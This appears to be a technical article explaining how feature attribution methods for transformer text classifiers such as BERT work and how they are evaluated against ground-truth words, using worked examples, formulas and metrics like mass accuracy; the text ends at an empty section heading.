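# Ground-truth evaluation of feature attribution methods for transformer text classifiers

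## Text classifiers, attribution scores and ground truth

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with a hundred million or more adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell why a classifier made a decision by reading those numbers. Feature attribution methods instead give each word of the text a score that is supposed to be high if the word mattered to the decision. Developers use the scores to look for faults, such as a review classifier reacting to an actor's name rather than the reviewer's opinion.

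Different attribution methods often give different scores for the same decision, so the methods themselves need checking. One way to check a method is ground-truth evaluation. Before running the method, an experimenter fixes the set of words that a correct attribution must highlight (the ground truth), and then measures how much of the highlighting falls on them. Determining which words belong in that set is harder than taking the measurement.

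### One sentence through BERT

Attribution methods are usually tested on BERT, a language model from Google, or a close relative of it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model in two sizes, the smaller with 110 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" is enough to show how a classifier gets from text to a label. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) uses it to demonstrate software for comparing attribution methods, with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model of the same family, as the classifier. The layer sizes given here are those of the smaller BERT.

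The tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". The sample sentence becomes seven tokens, one for each of its six words and one for the exclamation mark. BERT adds a special classification marker before them and a separator after them, for a total of nine positions.

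The embedding layer then turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. This vector is the sum of three others, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for the segment it belongs to, which matters only when the input is a pair of texts. The model has not yet applied attention, so "nap" has the same vector here as it would have at the same position in a leaflet about infant sleep. The table of token vectors has 30,000 entries of 768 numbers each, or about 23 million weights, a fifth of the model's total.

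Twelve attention layers follow. In each layer, the model updates the vector at every position using a weighted mixture of information from all the positions to its left and right. By the last layer, the vector at "nap" also depends on "great" and "movie". Attribution is hard partly because the information that came in with a word no longer stays at that word's position.

The classification head, finally, takes only the vector *C* that has formed at the classification marker. It holds one weight vector *w* for each label, multiplies each of them with *C* to get one raw score per label (a logit), and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

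*p*ₖ = exp(*w*ₖ·*C*) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ·*C*)

Attanasio and colleagues' classifier scored the sample sentence 0.92 positive, 0.06 neutral and 0.01 negative. Most people would read the sentence as a joke at the film's expense.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and retraining

The weights come from two rounds of training. In the first, called pre-training, Devlin and colleagues ran BERT over 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with a mask, and adjusted the weights to help the model restore the original tokens from the context on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text. Neither task needs human labels. Pre-training the smaller model took four days on sixteen specialised chips.

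The second round of training uses labelled examples to adapt the model to a task such as sentiment classification. Pre-training does not produce a head for that task, so the head starts from random weights. Devlin and colleagues also train all the other weights in this round, which takes at most an hour on a single machine of the same kind.

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) decide separately whether and how to train each of the three BERT components just described (embedding, attention and classification). They can leave a component fixed, fine-tune it by training it further from its pre-trained weights, or retrain it by replacing those weights with newly initialised ones and training them on the task data alone.

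A fine-tuned embedding layer starts from weights pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and it may keep associations that the new task doesn't need, such as one between "kitchen" and women. A retrained embedding layer learns only from the task data. Classifiers with these two kinds of embedding layer can label the same texts equally well and still differ in which words affect their predictions.

### Attribution scores

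An attribution score is a number that represents how important a word or token is to a classifier's output on one text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a model as a function *f* that maps an input *x* with *d* features to a single number *f*(*x*), and an attribution as a vector φ(*f*, *x*) of *d* numbers that divides the credit or blame for *f*(*x*) among the features. For a text classifier, the features are the tokens and *f*(*x*) is the probability or logit of one chosen label, so a score always refers to a label. When a word is split into several tokens, experimenters need a rule for combining their scores. Wilming and colleagues add them, so the score of "benchmark" is the score of "bench" plus that of "mark".

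Software usually shows the result as a highlighted sentence. With the method SHAP and the label positive, the sample comes out like this:

> **Great** movie for a **great** nap!

The highlighting is based on the figures in the SHAP column below. The other columns show the scores Attanasio and colleagues obtained with three other methods for the same model, sentence and label. A negative score normally means that the token counts against the label.

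| Token | SHAP | LIME | Gradient | Integrated Gradients × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 | −0.10 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | −0.24 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

SHAP would confirm a developer's suspicion that the word "great" misled the classifier. LIME would contradict it, since it scores the second "great" as the strongest evidence against a positive label and "nap" as the strongest evidence for one. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar disagreement over a film review. For the same BERT classifier, one method gives the token "eastwood" the highest score, two others give it the lowest, and a fourth gives it a middling one. Sarpong and Commey attribute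 the disagreement to the assumptions each method makes, for instance about what it means for a word to be absent, and they hold that no method can avoid such assumptions. This may explain why the scores differ, but not which ones the developer should believe.

### Three meanings of a correct highlight

A highlighted word can be correct in at least three senses, and much confusion in the literature comes from mixing them up. It can be a word that people find relevant, a word that predicts the label in the data, or a word that the model used. Suppose a film review calls the plot dull and ends with "3 out of 10". A reader might well mark "dull" as relevant, and both "dull" and the rating probably predict the label. Bastings and colleagues cite demonstrations that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the prose when a numeric rating is present, so the model may have used only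 the rating.

Two of these answers are known as plausibility and faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to keep them apart. Plausibility is how well an attribution agrees with what people consider relevant, and faithfulness is how well it agrees with what the model relied on. An attribution can have either without the other, and the danger lies in one that is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual grounds.

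Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. If people could tell what the model relied on, they would not need the explanation. Showing that people perform better with the highlights does not establish faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users will soon perform better with it because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier decided.

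The remaining answer, what predicts the label in the data, differs from the other two but gets less attention. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. One variant of SHAP gave body mass index no credit. Another, which accounts for correlations between features, gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues regard neither variant as wrong. Someone refused a loan needs to know which features affected the bank's model's output, whereas a biologist searching for the genes behind a drug response cares about the genes and little about the model.

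Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object that popular methods systematically give importance to features that are independent of the label. Such scores are wrong if they are meant to describe the data, but may be correct if they are meant to describe the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make the same distinction between features responsible for the label and features that influence the prediction. They say most evaluations focus on the second kind, even when the model has learned a spurious correlation.

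### Why deleting words is only a proxy

It seems possible to test faithfulness directly, without ground truth, by deleting the high-scoring words and measuring how the output changes. The two standard measures do roughly this. Comprehensiveness is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*), the fall in the label's probability when the top-scoring words *R* are removed. Sufficiency is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*R*), the fall when only those words remain. If the scores are faithful, comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency small.

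Deletion tests can misjudge words that can stand in for each other. Take a classifier that calls a text positive if it contains either of two words (a logical OR), and a text that contains both. Deleting one word doesn't change the output, so the test scores that word as useless. Deleting the other as well makes the output drop, so the second word gets all the credit. Reversing the order of deletion would swap the scores, even though the classifier treats the two words exactly alike. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise this case against tests that remove features one after another. A sentence containing "great" twice could easily be an example. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that erasure tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently, which is false here. Deleting both words at once shows that they matter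 as a pair, but not how to divide the credit between them.

Deletion also makes the text unnatural. "Movie for a nap!" resembles little in a set of film reviews, so the output may change because the input is odd rather than because "great" is gone. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) therefore adds softer versions of both measures. Instead of removing whole tokens, these blank out a random part of each token's vector, and the size of that part depends on the token's score. Other researchers also delete the features from the training data and retrain the model. Zhou and colleagues answer that the new model may reach the old accuracy using different features. If the original model relied only on feature *x*₁ and the new one does just as well with *x*₂, the test will reject *x*₁, even though it was the correct attribution.

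Nor do the deletion tests agree among themselves. On the sample sentence SHAP has the best comprehensiveness (0.41) and the best sufficiency (0.09). But Attanasio and colleagues also compared each method's ranking with the effect of deleting single tokens, and there Integrated Gradients × input came out ahead of SHAP, by 0.52 to 0.43, although its comprehensiveness was 0.00. (Its scores are all negative and the software sets negative tokens aside before deleting, which probably explains the zero.)

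This happens in more than one program. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a model with four on-off features and three candidate attributions for one of its outputs. One candidate scores best on comprehensiveness, another on sufficiency, and the third on infidelity, which measures how far the change predicted by the scores is from the actual change in output when features change. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" leaves open choices that have to be made according to the purpose of the explanation.

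### Four ways to fix the answer beforehand

Ground-truth evaluation replaces this probing after the fact with a comparison against words that the experimenter knows in advance. The experimenter must still say which of the three questions the comparison addresses. In its online catalogue of evaluation methods, DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, classifies a comparison as a test of faithfulness if the way the data were created allows only one possible reason for the label, and as a test of plausibility if the ground truth comes from human judgement. DFKI adds that synthetic datasets do not always meet the first condition.

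Researchers have four ways of obtaining such words.

- Human marking: annotators pick out the words or sentences that in their view justify the label, called rationales.
- Task definition: the experimenter chooses a task in which the label depends by definition on a known stretch of text, such as the passage that contains the answer to a question.
- Planted words: the experimenter inserts a word or word pattern that decides the label, and then checks that the trained model depends on it.
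- Controlled association: the experimenter writes versions of each sentence that differ only in chosen words, for instance "she", "he" and "they", so that no other word has any statistical connection with the label.

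## How attribution methods score each word

Attribution methods score words in roughly three ways. Some measure how steeply the classifier's output changes as a word's vector changes. Some alter the text many times and compare the outputs. Others trace one output back through the network layer by layer. Every method has settings that aren't clear from its name, so two researchers who both report results for "integrated gradients" may have run rather different calculations.

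In the formulas below, *x*ᵢ is the embedding vector of token *i*, *s*ᵢ is the token's attribution score, and *f*(*x*) is still the output for one label.

### Gradients

The gradient of the output at token *i*, written ∇ᵢ*f*(*x*), is a list of 768 numbers. Each number is the rate at which the output changes when one coordinate of *x*ᵢ changes slightly. The software computes the gradient by running the text forward through the model and then working backward from the output to the embeddings. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the tokens.

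To highlight tokens, the experimenter has to reduce each token's 768 numbers to one. Bastings and colleagues compare three ways to do this: the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) and the mean. Suppose a toy classifier uses two-dimensional embeddings and reads the words "dull" and "plot".

| Word | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean |
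|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| plot | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Both norms rank "dull" first, while the mean ranks "plot" first. The L2 norm measures how fast the output can change when the vector moves slightly in any direction. The mean measures only the effect of raising every coordinate by the same amount. That direction has no special meaning in an embedding space, and large positive and negative entries cancel out in the mean. Unlike the mean, a norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against the label. Some researchers have dismissed the L2 norm for that reason, but on BERT it finds planted words far better than the mean does.

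"Mean" is ambiguous, because some researchers average the absolute values instead, which gives the L1 norm divided by 768 and therefore the same ranking as L1. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses either the L1 norm or the squared L2 norm, because both can be summed over the tokens in a word. Summing plain L2 norms can rank words differently from summing their squares. If a word has two tokens with L2 norms of 0.6 each, its total of 1.2 is higher than that of a one-token word with a norm of 1.0. With squared norms, the two-token word scores lower, at 0.72 compared with 1.0.

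The experimenter also has to choose whether *f* is the logit or the probability. With two labels, the gradient of the probability *p* is the gradient of the logit multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). Every word gets the same factor, so the ranking stays as it was. With three labels, as in the classifier that read "Great movie for a great nap!", the gradient of the probability of label *k* is

∇*p*ₖ = *p*ₖ(∇*z*ₖ − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ∇*z*ⱼ)

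where the *z* are the logits. A word that raises all three logits equally may score high on the logit, but it scores zero on the probability.

A more basic weakness of plain gradients is that they can be zero for an input that has changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a single-input network whose output is *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input has moved the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen in a classifier that is already certain of its label, when several words each push it well past the point where the output levels off.

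### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the embedding vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results:

*s*ᵢ = ∇ᵢ*f*(*x*) · *x*ᵢ

Gradient × input comes from linear models, where a coefficient times the value of its feature is exactly that feature's contribution to the output. For a neural network, the product estimates how much the output would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero and the slope stayed the same all the way. The score has a sign and doesn't require choosing a norm. But it is still zero in flat regions, as in the one-input example, where it is 0 × 2 = 0.

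Integrated gradients deals with this by measuring the slope at many points instead of one. The experimenter picks a baseline *b*, an input that stands for missing information, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text in *m* small steps. The score is the average gradient along the way times the distance covered:

*s*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ᵢ*f*(*b* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*)), for *k* = 1 to *m*

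In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, with enough steps, the scores of all the tokens add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum to within 5% of this difference, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it isn't close enough.

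A missing word is harder to represent than a missing image. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline. For text, they use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual token. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a word with the least possible importance. Bastings and colleagues also try the vectors of the mask token, which is used in pre-training, and the padding token, which fills short texts up to a common length. The choice of baseline changes both the path and the distance from the baseline to each word's vector, and a word whose vector is close to the baseline gets a score near zero whatever its role in the text.

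The choice between logit and probability matters more here than for plain gradients. Because *p*(1 − *p*) changes along the path, differentiating the probability gives more weight to the points where the classifier is undecided. This can change the ranking of the words even when there are only two labels.

### Why some scores contain the embedding vector

A gradient is a rate, like a price per square metre. To find how much of a house's price comes from its floor area, one multiplies that rate by the area. Plain gradient methods use only the rate, but gradient × input and integrated gradients are meant to divide an amount of output among the words, so they also multiply by how far each word's vector is from zero (*x*ᵢ) or from the baseline (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ).

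If "dull" in the toy classifier has the embedding (1, 1), its gradient × input score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. If the embedding changes to (1, −1) and the gradient stays the same, the score becomes 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the word counts strongly for the label instead of slightly against it. The L2 norm of the gradient is 1.0 in both cases.

In a real network, a new embedding would probably change the gradient too, because the software would measure it at a different point. This is the only way the embedding can affect a plain gradient score, but gradient × input and integrated gradients also multiply the gradient by a factor that depends on the embedding. This may matter when experimenters retrain the embedding layer and then compare the accuracy of the methods.

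### DeepLift and guided backpropagation

DeepLift and guided backpropagation both change the rules of the backward pass. DeepLift runs the model on the text and on a baseline, and records the values inside the network both times. On the way back, it replaces the slope of each non-linear unit *g* with the ratio of the two differences:

[*g*(*u*) − *g*(*u*₀)] / (*u* − *u*₀)

Here *u* is the unit's input for the text and *u*₀ is its input for the baseline. To score a word, the method combines these ratios and multiplies the result by *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. In the one-input example, the ratio is (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5 and the score is 1. This is the same score that integrated gradients gives, but computing it doesn't require stepping along a path.

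The drawback of this saving is that DeepLift's ratios don't always obey the chain rule. Ordinary slopes do, so they are the same however a network breaks a calculation into stages. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that give the same output for every input but get different DeepLift scores. They regard this as a defect, since credit for an output shouldn't depend on the network's internal wiring.

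Guided backpropagation computes gradients in the ordinary way but discards some of them. It passes a gradient back through a ReLU unit only if the unit was active and the incoming gradient is positive. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, describe the aim as highlighting only positive contributions. The method fails in the flat region, just as the plain gradient does. BERT uses a smoother unit called GELU instead of ReLU, so software that changes the rule only at ReLU units will return the plain gradient for BERT and label it guided backpropagation.

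### LIME

LIME treats the classifier as a sealed box. It makes many altered copies of the text, each with a random subset of the words missing, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. If *z*ᵢ is 1 when word *i* is present and 0 when it is missing, LIME looks for the weights *w* that minimise

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *w*₀ − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ]²

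where the first sum runs over the altered copies. The factor π(*z*) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, and *w*ᵢ is the score of word *i*.

The seven tokens of "Great movie for a great nap!" have only 128 possible subsets, so LIME could try them all. A 20-token sentence has about a million subsets. Bastings and colleagues use 100, 1,000 or 3,000 copies, and a second run with such a small sample can give somewhat different scores.

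The way a word is removed also varies. The software can replace the word with the mask token or the unknown-word token, or delete it. Deletion shortens the text and shifts every later word to a new position, so the classifier responds to these changes as well as to the missing word. The mask token preserves the positions, but the model may not have encountered it since pre-training. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is why the unknown-word token usually works better, since fine-tuning does include it.

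How well a linear model approximates a curved function also depends on the region it covers. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that if all the altered copies fall where the function is flat, LIME will miss an important word, just as the gradient does.

### Kernel SHAP and Gradient SHAP

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. To score a word, one adds it to a subset *S* of the other words, notes how much the output rises, and averages over all subsets:

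*s*ᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of words and |*S*| is the size of the subset. With these weights, a word's score is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. This handles the either-word case, where the deletion tests failed. Whichever of the two words is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each word gets ½.

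This doesn't make SHAP the only reasonable method. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. SHAP's rule splits the credit equally, while integrated gradients gives it all to the input of 1, because that input is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline. They call the preference for either result somewhat subjective.

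Exact scores are out of reach for all but short texts, and Kernel SHAP estimates them with the same kind of regression as LIME. The main difference is the weight of each altered copy:

π(*S*) = (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, |*S*|) · |*S*| · (*n* − |*S*|)]

C(*n*, |*S*|) is the number of subsets of that size. With seven words, a copy that keeps only one has a weight of 0.143, and one that keeps three has a weight of 0.014. Nearly empty and nearly complete copies therefore get the most weight, whereas LIME favours only the nearly complete ones. With these weights, the regression coefficients estimate SHAP's averages. Kernel SHAP still needs a stand-in for missing words, and the choice affects it much as it affects LIME.

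Gradient SHAP is closer to integrated gradients than to Kernel SHAP. It randomly draws a baseline from a collection and a point on the line from that baseline to the text, then multiplies the gradient at that point by *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. The score is the average over many draws. The label "SHAP" in a table of results can therefore refer to different methods. In EvalxNLP it refers to another variant, Partition SHAP. Wilming and colleagues report Kernel SHAP and Gradient SHAP separately. They ran all their methods at the default settings of the software library Captum, except LIME, for which they used the original LIME code.

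### Attention weights

Attention weights are tempting as scores because the model has already computed them. In each attention layer, every position produces three vectors known as the query, the key and the value. The match between one position's query and another's key sets the attention weight *A*, and the layer mixes the values in those proportions:

*A* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*), *O* = *AV*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the vectors of all positions, *d* is the length of a key, and *O* is the mixture. The smaller BERT does this in 12 parallel heads in each of its 12 layers, which makes 144 tables of weights for a single text. The simplest score is the average over all of them, as in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which uses it as a comparison method for image regions:

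*s*ᵢ = (1/*LH*) Σₗ Σₕ *A*ₗₕ(*t*, *i*)

*L* and *H* are the numbers of layers and heads, and *t* is the position whose output one wants to explain. In a BERT classifier, *t* would be the classification marker.

A plain average ignores how words mix from one layer to the next. Attention rollout accounts for this mixing by multiplying the tables of successive layers. If the marker's weight on "nap" is 0.5 in the second layer, and the weight of "nap" on "great" is 0.8 in the first, this route adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the score of "great".

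Neither version depends on the label, so the weights are the same whether one asks why the classifier scored the text as positive or why it didn't score it as negative. Both versions also ignore the value vectors, so a word can get a large weight even if its value vector is close to zero and adds almost nothing. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work in which transformers kept performing surprisingly well after researchers replaced the learned attention with fixed patterns. This implies that much of what determines the output lies elsewhere in the network.

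### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit receives an amount called its relevance and divides it among the units that fed into it. Ideally nothing disappears on the way, so that the scores of the words add up to the logit. In an ordinary linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to what it contributed:

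*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*x*ᵢ*W*ᵢⱼ / (Σₖ *x*ₖ*W*ₖⱼ + ε)] *R*ⱼ

In this formula, *x*ᵢ is the activation of input unit *i*, *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to unit *j*, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 4, they receive relevance scores of 3 and 1.

Transformers contain operations that this rule doesn't fit. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, add a rule for each:

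- **Activation units** such as GELU have one input and one output, so the relevance passes through unchanged.
- **Normalisation layers** also pass it on unchanged.
- **Products**, as in *AV* and *QK*ᵀ, give half the relevance to each factor.
- **The softmax** follows the rule *R*(*Z*ᵢ) = *Z*ᵢ[*R*(*A*ᵢ) − *A*ᵢ Σⱼ *R*(*A*ⱼ)], where *Z* = *QK*ᵀ/√*d* is its input.

At the bottom of the network, the 768 relevances of each embedding vector add up to the token's score.

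The rule for normalisation matters because gradient × input can fail at these layers. A normalisation layer rescales every vector to a standard spread. Doubling the vector barely changes the result, so the slope in the vector's direction, which gradient × input measures, is close to zero. According to Achtibat and colleagues, such a layer loses 99% of the relevance with common settings. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) names normalisation and attention heads as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable.

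That paper also introduced AttnLRP's main rival, CP-LRP. It treats the attention weights as fixed numbers and sends all the relevance to the values, so none reaches the queries and keys, even though they determine which words the model attends to. Achtibat and colleagues consider this a serious gap. But the softmax rule in their own method, AttnLRP, doesn't pass on all the relevance it receives. A softmax with *N* inputs that are all zero still gives each an output of 1/*N*. They assign this built-in share to a bias term rather than to any word, and count that relevance as accounted for. *HiLRP* (2026), however, reports that AttnLRP kept only 0.29 of the relevance in tests on image transformers, against 0.82 for CP-LRP, and concludes that AttnLRP's output is not really a division of the logit.

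You et al. object to splitting a product's score equally between its two factors. Take *y* = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that *y* = 24. If a network multiplies the first two inputs first, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The scores differ even though the function is the same and setting any one input to zero removes the whole 24.

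They also compared both variants with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in BERT's output when one token is masked. On short film reviews, CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with those scores and AttnLRP only 0.22. But when they removed words in the order each variant ranked them, AttnLRP scored slightly higher, 0.83 to 0.79. On long reviews, the two variants' correlations with leave-one-out were nearly equal. Leave-one-out is a doubtful standard for choosing between the variants because it is itself a deletion test and has the usual problem with interchangeable words.

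Arras and colleagues prove that one can compute both variants as a modified gradient × input. The software freezes certain quantities during the backward pass, such as the spread in a normalisation layer, and multiplies the resulting gradient by the embedding, so the relevance scores contain the embedding vector as a factor. On BERT, this implementation ran almost twice as fast as the original AttnLRP software. *Revisiting LRP* criticises earlier versions of LRP for ignoring the relevance that belongs to a word's position.

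ALTI-Logit, another decomposition method, traces the contributions of the attention blocks back to the words, but not those of the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Arras and colleagues test it on subject–verb agreement in other models but not in BERT, because BERT normalises after each block rather than before it and the method would need a substantial redesign to handle this.

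### What the methods cost to run

The table gives the number of passes through the model that each method needs for one text.

| Method | Passes | Embedding vector as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 forward | no |
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | no |
| Gradient × input, AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | yes |
| DeepLift | 2 forward, 1 backward | yes |
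| Integrated gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | yes |
| Gradient SHAP | 1 forward and 1 backward per random draw | yes |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | 1 forward per altered copy | no |

For 1,000 reviews, the gradient takes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, while LIME with 3,000 copies of each review takes 3 million forward passes. Methods that only run the model forward use less memory, because a backward pass needs the intermediate values of the layers. Running this many passes becomes impractical on models much larger than BERT, so Achtibat and colleagues left Kernel SHAP out of their tests on large language models. Wilming and colleagues, who used BERT, were able to run it on every sentence of their test sets.

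## How a score is compared with the marked words

An attribution method produces a list of scores for a text, while the ground truth is a list of ones and zeros. To compare methods, experimenters have to turn the two lists into a single number. They can do this in several ways, which don't always rank the same method highest.

The sentence "He loves his dog" is adapted from the data of Wilming and colleagues, where the classifier has to tell whether a sentence is in its male, female or non-binary version. The ground truth marks the gendered words, "He" and "his", so it is (1, 0, 1, 0). Suppose a method gives the four words the scores (0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10). The simplest comparison, called mass accuracy, divides the sum of the marked words' scores by the total, which gives 0.65 here.

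### From raw scores to word scores

Many methods also score BERT's classification marker and separator, although no annotator would mark them. If the separator alone scored as high as the example's four words together, mass accuracy would fall from 0.65 to 0.325. Bastings and colleagues avoid part of the problem by holding both special tokens fixed. LIME never removes them from its altered copies of the text. Integrated gradients with a mask-token baseline uses the same vectors for them in the baseline as in the text, so they score zero. Plain gradients can still give them nonzero scores, so the experimenter has to drop both positions before comparing the scores with the marked words.

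Negative scores are more troublesome. Suppose the method had given "loves" and "dog" the same scores with a minus sign.

| Treatment | He | loves | his | dog | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 2.17 |
| Absolute values | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Squares | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Negatives set to zero | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.00 |

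If negative scores are left as they are, the "share" comes out above 1, which is impossible for a share. The treatments in the other three rows are all defensible, yet their results range from mediocre to perfect. Zhou and colleagues take absolute values, so a word that counts strongly against the label is as important as one that counts strongly for it. Setting negatives to zero keeps only the evidence in favour of the label. The choice also affects the ranking of the words, because "loves" comes second by absolute value but last by signed value.

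Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, faced the same choice with images, where each pixel has three colour values and so three scores. They tried ten ways of reducing these scores to one positive number, and reported each attribution method's results using the way that worked best for it. This probably overstates how well the methods would work for a developer, who can't tell which way is best without ground truth.

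The next step is to match tokens to words, usually by adding up the scores of each word's tokens. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) does this for SHAP, so that the word scores add up to the same total as the token scores. Attanasio and colleagues instead keep the token scores and treat every token of a marked word as marked.

The two approaches can give different results. Suppose a tokenizer split "loves" into two pieces with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. Mass accuracy would stay at 0.65 because the pieces still add up to 0.25. But in a ranking of tokens, "his" (0.15) would rank above both pieces, moving up to second place, and the method would appear to rank the marked words perfectly. The result can also depend on whether the pieces are added before or after taking absolute values. If two pieces of a word score 0.3 and −0.3, adding them first gives the word a score of zero, while taking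 absolute values first gives it 0.6.

For mass accuracy, the experimenter then normalises the scores by dividing them by their total, so that they add up to 1. Wilming and colleagues normalise before they add up the scores for the pieces of each word. Normalising puts texts on the same scale, but it discards how large the scores were, so a text in which every score was close to zero counts as much as one with very high scores. Metrics that use only the ranking of the words by score don't need this step.

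Finally, the experimenter averages over the texts. Taking the mean of one number per text gives a four-word sentence as much influence as a page-long review. Pooling the scores of all texts before dividing lets the texts with the largest raw scores dominate. The number of trained models also matters, because scores can vary between training runs. Wilming and colleagues train each version of their classifier five times with different random seeds, so they can measure this variation. Bastings and colleagues report a single run of a single trained model, so small differences between methods in their results are hard to interpret.

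### Mass accuracy and what it forgives

With *G* for the set of marked words and *s*ᵢ for the score of word *i* after any treatment of negative values, mass accuracy is

MA = Σ_{*i* in *G*} *s*ᵢ / Σᵢ *s*ᵢ

Arras, Osman and Samek proposed a ratio called relevance mass accuracy for images. Zhou and colleagues use the same ratio with absolute values and call it attribution percentage.

Missing a marked word hardly lowers mass accuracy. If the example method moved all of the score for "his" to "He", giving (0.65, 0.25, 0, 0.10), its mass accuracy would still be 0.65. Wilming and colleagues chose the metric for this reason. Either pronoun is enough to identify the male version of the sentence, so a classifier may well use only one of them, and a method that highlights only that one would be right. Weight on unmarked words does lower the score, because it reduces the share left for the marked ones.

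This leniency suits ground truth with interchangeable words, but is less suitable when the classifier needs two words together, because a method could miss one of them and still get a perfect score. Mass accuracy also doesn't show whether a method used the classifier at all. A rule that always puts all the weight on the first word would score 1.0 on "He loves his dog". Arras, Osman and Samek mention a similar problem with photographs, where always pointing to the centre does well in some tests because the main object is often there.

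### Metrics that use only the order

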